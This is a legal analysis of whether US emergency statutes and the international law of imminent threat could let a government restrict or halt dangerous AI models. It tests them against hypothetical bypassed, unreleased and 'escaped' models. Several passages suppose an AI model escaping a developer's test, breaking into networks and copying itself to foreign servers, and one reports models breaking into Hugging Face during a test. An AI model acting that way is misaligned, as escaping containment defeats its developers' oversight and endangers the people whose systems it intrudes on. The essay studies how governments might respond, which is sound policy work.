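In 2025 Trump declared that drug trafficking and trade deficits were unusual and extraordinary threats, and imposed tariffs on goods from nearly every country. Small businesses and twelve states sued. Their main argument was that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. They also argued, as Just Security explains, that even if it did, Trump had not met the statute's conditions. Three courts therefore had an opportunity to explain what counts as an unusual and extraordinary threat.

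The first was the Court of International Trade, which hears disputes about imports. In *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump*, three of its judges struck down both sets of tariffs in May 2025. They held that the trade-deficit tariffs had to comply with the more specific Trade Act of 1974, which caps such surcharges at 15% and 150 days. They did not decide whether the deficits were unusual and extraordinary.

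The drug tariffs failed because they did not "deal with" drug trafficking. The government argued that tariffs would pressure Canada, Mexico and China to act against traffickers, but the judges thought that "deal with" required a more direct link, like that between a dam and the flood it holds back. They also rejected the argument that courts could not review whether a measure deals with a threat, reasoning that Congress had not made the powers available whenever a president "finds" one.

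The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from that court, affirmed the result 7–4 in August 2025, but on different grounds. The majority held that the power to "regulate" imports did not cover tariffs as sweeping as these. Taranto noted in dissent that this reasoning concerned only the powers the Act lists, not the conditions for using them.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on 20 February, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that this was the only question before the Court. Justice Elena Kagan (2026), concurring, combined the Act's nine verbs, including "block", "regulate" and "prohibit", with its eleven kinds of transaction and counted 99 actions a president may still take against a foreign threat. None of them raises revenue, but all of them restrict or control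 foreign commerce, and a president worried about an AI model would want such restrictions.

The majority did not address what makes a threat unusual, as Justice Brett Kavanaugh confirmed in a footnote to his opinion for the three dissenters. He called the challengers' argument "insubstantial" and referred readers to Taranto's dissent. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting separately, mentioned in passing that the conditions for using IEEPA were "satisfied here". These remarks show how three justices might vote in a future case, but they are not binding.

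The Court also left open whether judges may review a president's declaration of emergency. The government had claimed that they cannot. Roberts described this claim without accepting or rejecting it, in a passage that only two other justices joined. In the same part of the opinion, he quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Lower courts have usually deferred to the president. In 1986, for example, a federal judge in Massachusetts treated President Reagan's finding that Nicaragua posed an unusual and extraordinary threat as a political question.

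A court would probably defer to a president who declared an emergency over a dangerous AI model, if the threat really was foreign. Careful test results would give the president a better record than Trump had when he declared an emergency over trade deficits that went back decades. IEEPA also allows the government to show classified evidence to a judge in private, though that provision creates no right to judicial review.

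The president would still have to choose a measure that deals with the threat. Chachko proposes that courts also apply a check she calls "authority-matching". If a president uses a broad emergency statute in a new way, and a narrower statute normally governs the subject, judges should presume that Congress wanted the narrower one to apply. The United States has no general licensing law for AI models, so the presumption would seldom apply to them except where export controls already do. If Congress passed a licensing law, IEEPA might become harder to use against a model.

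### American models and foreign misusers

The House report made clear that IEEPA was not for purely domestic problems. Section 1701 does allow for mixed ones, however, because only a "substantial part" of the threat's source has to be abroad. (Roberts paraphrased this as a threat "originating primarily" abroad, which sounds stricter, but nothing in the case depended on the difference.)

Past emergencies support two ways of locating the source of a threat that involves an American model and a foreign criminal. In the drug orders of 2025, Trump located the source where the opioids came from, which was abroad, even though the people who bought them were American. By that reasoning, an American model is a domestic threat wherever its users live. In the hacking emergency, Obama located the source in the people who would do the harm, regardless of who had made their tools. Applied to AI, this approach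 means that foreign misusers could turn an American model into a foreign threat.

Biden's rule for cloud companies is the best support for the second answer, since the computers were American and only the customers were foreign. The wording of section 1701 is also compatible with that answer, because a threat usually comes from somebody. A lawyer would not ordinarily call an American gun factory the source of a foreign army's invasion.

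This reply works best in the bypassed model case. The model has users in many countries, and some foreign governments and criminal gangs already attack American hospitals and companies. Nobody knows of any misuse so far, but IEEPA requires only a threat. A president could declare an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that use advanced AI, or rely on the one Obama declared. The president could then order the developer to suspend foreign accounts until it had fixed the weakness.

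Such an order would not reduce the domestic part of the danger. In the hypothetical hospital example, the chance of serious harm within 30 days rose to 3.24% after someone published a bypass. If two-thirds of this risk came from people abroad, suspending their accounts would reduce the total to about 1.1% at best, and by less if some of them posed as users in the United States and kept their access.

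A president might try to shut the model down for everyone, on the ground that nothing else would keep foreigners out. A shutdown would deal with the foreign threat, but it would also stop millions of Americans from using an American product, and IEEPA's powers apply only to property in which a foreigner has an interest. The government would be using a foreign threat to justify a mostly domestic measure, and after *Learning Resources* it could not count on judges to read the Act broadly enough to allow that.

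The risk of foreign misuse is a much weaker basis for an emergency when the model is unreleased, because no foreign misuser has access to it. A president could plausibly declare an emergency over foreign theft of AI models in general and forbid the developer to transfer this one abroad, but the developer has no plans to do that. The important decision is whether to release the model at all, and an order that dealt only with foreign theft would not stop a release to Americans.

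The reply does not apply to the escaped model case, because no person misused the model. The threat began in a US company's test. If the model had broken into a network in Germany, the victim would be foreign, but the source would still be American. The answer might change if the model had copied itself to servers abroad and were launching attacks from there, because part of the threat would then come from outside the country. At the stage described, the developer cannot tell whether this has happened, so a president who declared an emergency on that basis would be relying on a fact that nobody had established.

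IEEPA thus gives its weakest support when the danger is nearest. A harm already under way inside the United States does not count as an "unusual and extraordinary threat", even though the president declared an emergency in Executive Order 14105 over a rival's progress towards a capability it may never use.

### The same models built abroad

If a foreign company had trained the three models in its own country, the question of whether the threat had a foreign source would largely be settled. The unreleased model would resemble the proliferation that Clinton described in 1994, and a president could declare an emergency based on the capability finding alone. Ties between the developer and a hostile government would strengthen the case, but section 1701 requires only that the source be foreign. A model from a friendly country could therefore qualify, though declaring an emergency over it might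 seriously strain relations with that country.

Getting the evidence would be harder. American officials could test a public foreign model, but they would probably learn about an unreleased one from spies, leaks or the developer's own statements. They would also have less control over the result. IEEPA covers people and property subject to US jurisdiction, so a president could cut the foreign developer off from American investors, cloud computers, suppliers and banks, but this would not delete a finished model from a server in another country. Wilfully violating such an order can carry up to 20 years in prison.

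For the bypassed model, the president could try to keep Americans from using the service or American companies from hosting it. For the escaped model, the president could freeze the developer's assets in the United States and prohibit dealings with companies that host copies. Because the model itself has no assets to freeze, these measures would work by putting pressure on people who might be able to stop it.

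### Limits on what an order could do

Even after a valid declaration, the president may restrict only transactions involving property in which a foreign country or its nationals have "any interest". Courts have read these words broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of an Islamic charity incorporated in Illinois because foreigners stood to benefit from those assets.

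A foreign developer's model would easily meet the requirement of a foreign interest in property. A foreign customer's paid account with an American developer probably would too, since the customer has rights under the contract. The unreleased American model is more doubtful. If the developer has foreign shareholders, the government could argue that they have an interest in the model. But shareholders do not normally own a company's property, and many large American companies have some foreign shareholders, so the requirement would exclude very little if owning shares were enough.

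Since 1988, IEEPA has also barred the president from restricting, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of "information or informational materials". In 1994, Congress broadened the exemption to cover these materials in any format or medium. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news feeds. Another exemption covers personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

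Courts applied both exemptions against Trump in 2020, after he declared the Chinese-owned video app TikTok a danger to national security and tried to ban it under IEEPA. In September Judge Carl Nichols, in Washington, blocked an order removing the app from American app stores. The government argued that it was regulating business deals between companies, not the videos. Nichols replied that cutting off the app would at least indirectly restrict the videos, which were informational materials, and the messages that users sent one another. In October Judge Wendy Beetlestone, in Philadelphia, blocked further restrictions in a suit by TikTok creators, also relying on the exemption for informational materials.

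Both rulings were preliminary, and the cases never reached the Supreme Court because Biden withdrew the orders in 2021. The rulings still show that a judge may accept a president's security concerns but block the measures meant to address them.

An order banning a foreign chatbot from the United States would invite the same challenge as the TikTok restrictions, because a chatbot also sends material across borders, in its case text and pictures. The government could answer that the exemption doesn't cover a chatbot's replies because they are written on demand. The Treasury's sanctions rules for Iran, for example, apply the exemption only to works that are fully created when the transaction takes place, and a reply does not exist until somebody asks for it. The TikTok rulings weaken this answer somewhat, since they protected a platform whose users would go on making new videos.

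Courts have not yet decided whether a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are more like published information or part of a machine. Weights are information in the everyday sense, and a developer that posts them online for anyone to download is publishing them much as others publish a dataset. But they are also the working part of a machine, and a user who downloads a dangerous model's weights gets something that can carry out a cyberattack, which no film or news feed can do.

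The government's position is stronger for exports than for imports. The exemption does not cover exports that were subject to certain controls under an older export law, including controls meant to prevent the spread of weapons. Congress has since replaced most of that law with ECRA, so lawyers could argue about how this exception works now. The exception at least suggests that Congress did not want "information" to include every sensitive technical file. Imports have no matching exception, so a president might find it easier to keep an American model's weights in the country than to keep a foreign model's weights out.

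A written description of a safeguard bypass is much closer to what Congress meant to protect. In the bypassed model case, a president might be able to suspend foreign users' access to the model for two weeks while the developer worked on a fix. But IEEPA would probably not let the president stop the researchers from publishing their method in a foreign journal during that time.

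## Other US powers that could reach a model made at home

IEEPA requires a threat to have a foreign source, so a president would need a law without that requirement to stop an American company's model. In September 2026 President Trump said that he already had such laws and named the Defense Production Act. Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that experts warned nobody had tested these Cold War tools on the most advanced models. Section 706 of the Communications Act and the Stafford Act also cover threats that begin at home.

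None of their triggers contains the word "imminent", and all of them can apply before any harm has happened.

| Power | Operative words | Must harm have occurred? | Must it be near? | What the president can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 101 | "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | No | No | Put chosen contracts first and allocate resources |
| Communications Act, section 706(c) | "public peril or disaster or other national emergency", or war or a threat of war | No | Not expressly, but the peril must already exist | Close radio stations and some other devices |
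| Communications Act, section 706(d) | "a state or threat of war" | No | Not expressly, but the threat must already exist | Close wire facilities |
| Stafford Act emergency | "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe" | No | No | Send federal aid |

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, to get industry to supply the military. Section 101, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*, applies to any contract the president deems "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The president can require a company able to perform such a contract to accept it and put it ahead of other work, and can also allocate materials, services and facilities.

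Section 101 has no real test of necessity, because a contract can be appropriate without being necessary. It does not depend on an emergency either, since the U.S. Code requires agencies to write rules for using these powers "under both emergency and nonemergency conditions". The Act's opening findings, in the U.S. Code (2023), are a little stricter. They mention diverting materials and facilities from ordinary use when defence needs "cannot otherwise be satisfied in a timely fashion", but Congress did not make this a condition for using the power.

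"National defense" is a loose term too. Congress has gradually widened it from military readiness to include natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other national emergencies (Congressional Research Service, 2020). The Act's findings also refer to "domestic or foreign threats". Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains of an "ever-expanding definition". A president could easily apply the term to a model that helps people make biological weapons, without evidence that anyone planned to use the model that way.

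The original Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. A president therefore cannot use the Act to take a dangerous model from its developer.

### The safety reports of 2023

President Biden used the Defense Production Act in Executive Order 14110 to make AI developers report to the government on their most powerful models. The reports had to cover training, how developers protected the models' weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the models do harmful things. The Commerce Department began requiring these reports by 29 January 2024, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*.

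The order did not specify a section of the Act, but the Institute thinks Biden relied mainly on section 705, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when that is necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The government could therefore ask about a model's capabilities before the model had hurt anybody.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, objected that the order stretched the Act, because collecting safety tests did not serve the Act's traditional purpose of boosting production, building stockpiles and securing goods. Other critics argued that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute's memorandum calls the critics' arguments "legally dubious", which is surely right about the emergency argument, since the Act also applies in ordinary times. The objection about information is better, although section 705 is expressly about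 gathering information. The Commerce Department had mostly used it to survey particular industries at a single point in time, whereas Biden wanted reports "on an ongoing basis". In 1992 President George H. W. Bush said that using section 705 even for such surveys in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into Americans' lives.

Biden's order used the Act to require developers to report their test results. Nobody had sued over the requirement by the spring of 2024, and Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. The order is a precedent for demanding information about a latent capability, though no court has approved it. It is not a precedent for stopping a model, because it did not require developers to pass the tests.

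### Could the Act halt a model?

The Institute describes two ways of turning section 101 into a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its safety conditions, or it could order companies that did not meet those conditions to put other work first.

The second method would be clumsy. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and the government places a priority order for cyber-defence work that needs 30,000 of them. The developer must do that work first, but could still run its dangerous model on the other 70,000. To stop the model, the government would have to order enough work to occupy every chip, and keep paying for it. Withholding chips might delay training a new model, but a finished model needs far fewer chips to run than it took to train.

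Presidents have not used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used priority orders to get masks and ventilators sooner, which is the Act's usual purpose. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggests saving the allocation power for "a moment of emergency".

Schadlow, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, quotes a 1950 description of the Act as a way to "cut down the production of non-essential civilian goods". Critics of Biden's order therefore oversimplified when they also said that the Act was about production, "not restriction". But those cuts were meant to free scarce materials for defence. If the armed forces needed a company's chips, a president could probably put that need ahead of the company's own projects, which might stop a dangerous model as a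 side effect. Leaving the chips idle because the model itself was the danger would be much harder to justify.

The Act is better suited to a government that wants greater use of a model. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic open its technology to unrestricted military use. Officials warned that they might invoke the Act to use Anthropic's products without its approval, which some experts told the Associated Press would be unprecedented. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic refused and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its tools.

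The Act could also help developers that want to slow down together but fear antitrust suits. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives those companies a defence against lawsuits over what they do under them. The Institute suggests that developers could use it to share information about dangerous capabilities, or even to agree on a pause. The president must first find that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat" to national defence or its preparedness programmes. Trump made such a finding about munitions and supply chains on 11 June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Because the section says "may", a finding of dangerous capability should be enough. But a developer that wanted to release its model could decline to sign.

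Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and let it lapse for part of October and November 2025. The latest extension, in a stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026), runs until 11 December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* describes a bill that would have added five years to the previous expiry date of 30 September. Another proposal, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would bar the government from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market for more than a year, with a possible 180-day extension.

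If the Act expires, the president loses sections 101 and 705. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists section 708 among the few provisions with no expiry date, so that section would survive. The government could still approve a voluntary pause but could not use the Act to demand a safety report.

### Section 706 and the power to close facilities

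Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606, "War powers of President") comes closest to a shutdown power. The president can use subsection (c) only after proclaiming an actual or threatened war, or a "public peril or disaster or other national emergency", and must also consider the measure necessary for national security or defence.

A peril is a danger rather than an injury, so the harm may still lie ahead. But officials have not always read "public peril" broadly. The rules on wartime use of the radio spectrum in the Code of Federal Regulations refer to public peril "or other wartime emergency", which suggests a military danger. FEMA's training page, *Section 706 of 47 U.S.C. 606, Priority Communications*, includes disasters and other national emergencies, which is closer to the statute.

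After the proclamation, the president may close "any station for radio communication", or any device that emits radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and is usable as a navigational aid more than five miles away. Congress clarified the part about devices in 1951 to cover equipment that might help an enemy navigate.

The Institute for Law & AI thinks a data centre could arguably qualify, because computers emit some radiation in that range and a model running on them might help somebody navigate. But that reading would also cover nearly any laptop that could run a mapping program. The 1951 Congress was worried about signals that could guide an enemy, and running software that can give directions does not make a data centre a radio beacon.

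Subsection (d) is a better match. It covers "any facility or station for wire communication", and a data centre depends on cables to serve its users. A court would still have to accept that a building used mainly for computing is a communication facility. If it did not, closing the network facilities that connect the building might still cut off the model.

The trigger is much stricter, however, because public peril is not enough and the president must proclaim "a state or threat of war involving the United States". Congress added the subsection in January 1942, weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The congressional committee report *Powers of President* explained that it would extend the president's existing power over radio to wires "in time of war or threatened war". A foreign government preparing to attack with an AI model might create a threat of war, but an accident in an American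 company's test would not.

Neither subsection of section 706 gives the president a general power over access to software. The president can suspend or amend communications rules, but only if the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones, could lawfully have made the same change itself. A president could not use the section to create a licence for AI models.

The Institute's memorandum also states that nobody has ever used subsection (c). That seems too strong, since the notes to the statute list an order on the control of radio stations that President Roosevelt issued on 10 December 1941. Using it on an AI data centre would still be new. The penalties are dated. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a fine of at most $5,000. A person faces up to a year in prison, or up to 20 years for acting with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

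### The Stafford Act and disasters that have not happened

The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster-relief law, defines an emergency as any "occasion or instance" for which the president decides that states need federal help to save lives, to protect property, or "to lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". A catastrophe can be averted only before it happens, so the definition must cover future harm, but it doesn't specify how soon the harm has to come.

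The cause doesn't matter much either. The definition listed hurricanes, earthquakes, fires and other catastrophes until Congress dropped the list in 1988. A biological attack planned with a model's help could qualify, as could a threatened failure of hospital computers.

The rules for a "major disaster" are far stricter. The event must be a natural catastrophe, fire, flood or explosion, and it must cause serious damage. If an AI-assisted attack shut down a city's hospitals without causing a fire, flood or explosion, the president could declare an emergency but not a major disaster.

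A president who declares an emergency can direct federal agencies to use their existing powers and resources to support the states. The government might send staff, equipment and money, but it gains no general authority over the company that caused the danger. Hazard mitigation is one of the Act's purposes, and a lawyer could argue that it includes halting a model. But the U.S. Code's *Findings, Declarations, and Definitions* speaks of "encouraging" mitigation, not ordering it, and gives land-use and construction rules as examples.

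### The unreleased and escaped models

The unreleased model could help a beginner make a biological weapon, so the Defense Production Act's trigger is easy to satisfy. While the Act remains in force, the president could again demand test results and details of the developer's security, and could order masks or medicines in case the model got out. The Stafford Act might let federal agencies help states prepare for an attack if the president decided the states needed the help now. Neither law clearly lets the president forbid the model's release.

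Section 706 is no better. With the model locked away and nobody trying to steal it, the president would struggle to show a present "public peril", let alone a threat of war. If the developer announced a release for the following week, the case for peril would be stronger, but subsection (c) would still not cover the relevant equipment.

In the escaped model case, the president could use the Defense Production Act to make security firms put the clean-up ahead of other customers' work. The president could also declare an emergency under the Stafford Act if the intrusion might have reached systems that whole communities rely on. A minor breach at one private company would not normally need federal disaster aid.

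Officials would probably most want to disconnect the affected servers, but Section 706's power over wires requires a threat of war, which is absent here. "Public peril" describes the situation fairly well, but it triggers the power over radio stations and navigational devices. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, Trump said that the administration was considering controls on AI (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*). Section 706 would not have given him a clear way to shut the test down.

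Under all three laws, the powers that are easiest to trigger mainly let the government buy goods, gather information or send help. Only the wartime power over wire communications comes near to authorising a shutdown, and it is the hardest to trigger. Congress had good reason to set a stricter condition for that power, since closing a communications network by mistake does much more damage than ordering unneeded masks.

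A president could try to rely on the Defense Production Act, which is easy to invoke, and read its power to "allocate" very broadly. The Supreme Court's tariff decision suggests this might fail, because the Court based it on the limits of the powers IEEPA grants rather than on whether the threat was real. A court could accept that a dangerous model concerned the national defence, yet hold that a power to allocate chips does not include a power to ban what runs on them.

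## The Caroline test and its later readings

None of the modern American statutes described so far requires a president to show that harm is imminent. International law is stricter about the use of force. Governments that claim a right to strike before an enemy attacks generally accept that the attack must at least be imminent, and they trace that condition to the dispute over the burning of the steamboat Caroline.

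### The raid and Webster's letter

In December 1837, after a failed rebellion in Upper Canada (now southern Ontario), the rebel leader William Lyon Mackenzie retreated to Navy Island in the Niagara River and declared a republic. American sympathisers carried men and supplies to the island on a steamer, the *Caroline*. On the night of 29 December, Canadian militia under a Royal Navy officer crossed to the American shore, drove off the people on board, set the boat on fire and sent it towards Niagara Falls. At least one American died.

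Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, called the boat piratical and pleaded self-defence. The United States formally demanded redress in May 1838, according to the Naval Marine Archive's *The case of Alexander McLeod*. The dispute resumed in November 1840, when New York arrested Alexander McLeod, a Canadian, for murder and arson. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *People v. Alexander McLeod, 1841* recounts that he had boasted of joining the raid and killing an American. Fox demanded his release, arguing that the raid was an act of the British government, for which no individual should stand trial.

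Secretary of State Daniel Webster replied on 24 April 1841. He largely accepted the point about individuals, but he rejected the plea of self-defence. Britain, he wrote, would have to show a necessity of self-defence, "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He went on to explain what that would involve, and his demands fall under three headings:

- Nearness: the need had to leave no time to deliberate. Britain had to show that the raiders could not have waited for daylight.
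- Lack of alternatives: Britain had to show that warning the people on board was impracticable or would have been useless, and that seizing and holding the boat would not have been enough.
- Proportion: the raiders must have done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". Webster objected that they had attacked while unarmed men were asleep on board, without trying to separate the innocent from the guilty.

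Webster put the burden of proof on the government that had used force. Ten years later, the Supreme Court similarly put it on the officer who had taken Harmony's wagons.

Lord Ashburton, whom Britain sent to Washington in 1842, accepted Webster's principle and argued that the raid satisfied it. The English lawyer Robert Phillimore also defended the raid in 1842, pointing out that the rebels on Navy Island had American artillery and were firing on the British frontier day and night, while the steamer kept them fed and armed. In *The Merits of the Case*, Craig Forcese quotes both Phillimore and a modern historian who thought the raid fell well short of Webster's requirements.

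If Phillimore had his facts right, the attack on Canada had already begun, so the most famous case of anticipatory self-defence was arguably not anticipatory. Webster was also writing about a raid into a country at peace with Britain, whose government, he insisted, was trying to keep its citizens out of the fighting, so he had no reason to consider what Britain might do about a government that was preparing to attack. Supporters of a looser test can fairly point this out, but later lawyers applied his words much more widely. In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal used them to reject the argument that Germany had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing.

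### Article 51 of the UN Charter

The UN Charter of 1945 forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. Article 51 makes an exception for "the inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". Collective self-defence means helping another state defend itself. A state that uses this right must report to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

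On the simplest reading, the exception does not cover an attack that has not yet occurred. The drafters banned force in general and made the exception depend on an armed attack, which other governments can see. Outsiders cannot check a claim about what a rival was about to do, and a government that gets this wrong starts the war it feared. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) takes this view of the text.

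The opposing case rests on the word "inherent" and on the phrase that introduces the exception, "nothing in the present Charter shall impair". Its supporters argue that states already had a right to stop an imminent attack, and that a treaty that preserves this right cannot have removed part of it. They add that it would be absurd to make a government watch enemy bombers approach and wait for the first explosion. Lawyers who prefer the narrow reading can partly answer this by treating the attack as under way once the bombers take off, but this moves their test away from the visible event that made it attractive.

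If the older right survived 1945, as the argument from "inherent" holds, its limits presumably survived too. A government that uses this argument to get around the words "if an armed attack occurs" therefore has to accept something like Webster's conditions.

Most of the practical dispute is therefore about what counts as imminent. Brian Finucane, who has helped draft American notices to the Security Council, writes in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Just Security) that the United States and other countries accept anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack. He adds that the US government has never adopted a theory of preventive force, meaning force against a danger that may arise later.

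### From the clock to the last window

In 2002, a year after the attacks of 11 September, the Bush administration argued that the old signs of an imminent attack had become unreliable. Lawyers had usually looked for armies, navies or air forces visibly preparing to strike, but terrorists and "rogue states" might use weapons they could hide and deliver without warning. *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, a chapter of that year's National Security Strategy, therefore proposed to "adapt the concept of imminent threat" to what adversaries could do and wanted to do. The United States would act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

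The strategy also argued that the case for acting early grew with the size of the threat, so a sufficiently destructive weapon could justify action despite considerable doubt about when it would be used. According to Brookings' *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy*, critics immediately called the doctrine dangerous and destabilising. The administration used a different legal basis for invading Iraq the following year. As Finucane notes, it claimed that Iraq had materially breached a Security Council ceasefire resolution.

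Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, offered a more careful version in 2012. After discussions with government lawyers from several countries, he published a set of principles on self-defence against armed groups. To decide whether an attack is imminent, he proposed that a government consider at least:

- the nature of the threat and how immediate it is
- how probable an attack is
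- whether the attack would continue an existing pattern of armed activity
- how much harm it would probably do if nobody intervened
- whether there will be other chances to stop it effectively, with less harm to bystanders.

The last item is the main source of the last-window reading, under which a threat is imminent when waiting longer would forfeit the last effective chance to stop it. Suppose an intelligence service finds a group that plans to bomb an airliner this winter. Tonight the group is in a known house, and tomorrow it will leave for a region where nobody can follow it. The bombing may be two months away, so it is not imminent judged by time alone, but it is imminent tonight under the last-window reading. It would not be imminent if the police could arrest the whole group at an airport next week, because tonight would no longer be the last chance.

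The idea spread quickly among governments. The State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, endorsed Bethlehem's factors in April 2016, and in December the Obama administration listed them in a report on the legal framework for its military operations. Bethlehem had written about armed groups, but the administration extended his factors to states, saying it would consider them before any first use of force "against another State or on its territory". A government is easier to watch and negotiate with than a terrorist cell, so the chance to stop it is less likely to disappear suddenly.

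In *Attorney General's speech at the International Institute for Strategic Studies* (January 2017), the UK attorney general, Jeremy Wright, adopted the factors for attacks by armed groups. He listed questions that British ministers ask, including "Could this be our last clear opportunity to take action?" Like Bethlehem, he thought a government need not know where an attack will happen or exactly what form it will take, as long as it has a reasonable and objective basis for expecting one.

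He also said it was "absolutely not" the British position that a state may use force "to prevent a threat from materialising in the first place". He wanted clear evidence that somebody was planning and directing attacks.

### Imminence and opportunity

On the last-window reading, an attack could count as imminent partly because the target is about to move house or new air defences are due in the spring, even though neither brings the attack any closer. Rights Watch (UK)'s *Most significant shift in a generation* objected to Wright's speech, arguing that imminence requires a specific, identifiable attack in the foreseeable future. In Just Security's *The United Kingdom's "Modern Law of Self-Defence"*, a legal analyst complained that Wright had failed to distinguish two very different interpretations of imminence.

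The problem is worse with states. A rival that is growing stronger is nearly always easiest to attack before it has finished, so a government that looked only at its own opportunities could find a last chance to act almost anywhere.

Defenders of the reading can answer that opportunity is only one of five factors. In the airliner example, tonight matters only because the group has a plan, and its members' leaving town would not justify force without one. Defenders can add that a right of self-defence would do little to protect the passengers if it began only after defence had become impossible.

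That answer is good when there is evidence of a plan. It is much weaker when the evidence shows only what an adversary could do. The government then has to infer the plan from the capability or from general hostility, and its argument rests mostly on the claim that its chance to act is closing. (Some philosophers would drop imminence altogether and ask only whether force is necessary.) Attacks on nuclear programmes are the best real test of such arguments, because the attacking governments openly named a future capability as their concern.

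### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel believed that Iraq would use it to make bombs. Iraq had no bomb yet, and the reactor was not running.

Three decades before Bethlehem wrote his list, Israel justified bombing Iraq's Osirak reactor by saying that it would soon be in operation, and that bombing it after that would spread radioactive material over Baghdad. This argument fits Bethlehem's fifth factor almost exactly, which is the likelihood that a state will have other opportunities to defend itself effectively with less collateral harm.

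The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack anyway in Resolution 487. Finucane quotes the American view that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that having the military means to harm or even destroy another country was not in itself "a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". The United States thus plainly rejected capability alone as a justification for force, and its reasoning covered capabilities a state already has as well as half-built reactors.

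### Iran in 2025

On 13 June 2025, Israel struck Iranian nuclear and missile sites and killed people who worked on the nuclear programme. Sa'ar and Danon (2025), in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, told the Security Council that the operation was meant to neutralise an "existential and imminent threat". Gideon Sa'ar, the foreign minister, wrote that Iran had secretly sped up its weapons work and planned to produce 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years. He also cited Iran's threats to destroy Israel and the hundreds of missiles it had fired at Israel in April and October 2024.

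Israel could point to more than a capability, because Iran had said that it wanted Israel gone and had recently attacked it. But the critical sentence of the letter describes "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". That sentence is about losing the chance to stop Iran from getting a bomb, not about Iran using one.

An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of Jewish lawyers, argues that Israel was entitled to assume that Iran would fire a nuclear warhead as soon as it had produced one. If that is right, the last chance to stop Iran from producing a warhead is practically also the last chance to stop it from using one. But the assumption requires Iran's leaders to have been willing to invite devastating retaliation as soon as they had a warhead, and threats and conventional missile attacks are only modest evidence of that.

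On 22 June the United States joined in, bombing nuclear facilities at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Dorothy Shea, then the senior American diplomat at the UN, gave the legal case in the US Mission's *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025). She wrote that the strikes aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and to stop it from obtaining and using a nuclear weapon. She claimed collective self-defence of Israel without using the word "imminent", relying instead on four decades of Iranian hostility and the failure of diplomacy. She warned that it would be "catastrophically dangerous to assume" Iran would not use a bomb.

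Anthropic reasoned similarly when it added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out a dangerous capability, but under Webster's test the attacking government must prove that its attack was necessary.

Iran wrote to the UN secretary-general and cited Resolution 487 against both Israel and the United States, as The New Region's *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025) reported. Within days of Israel's attack, Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie defended its legality, but a later post for CERL, a centre on ethics and the rule of law, concluded that it was illegal. A post on Opinio Juris called both countries' strikes "manifest violations". Although it read Article 51 narrowly, it also considered whether an Iranian attack had been imminent and found that none was.

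### Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026, a few days after inconclusive US-Iranian talks, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other senior figures. According to The Algemeiner's *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran's 'Aggression' Over Decades* (2026), President Trump's stated aims included destroying Iran's missiles and navy and preventing it from getting a nuclear weapon. He also urged Iranians to overthrow their government, which is hard to present as the minimum that self-defence required.

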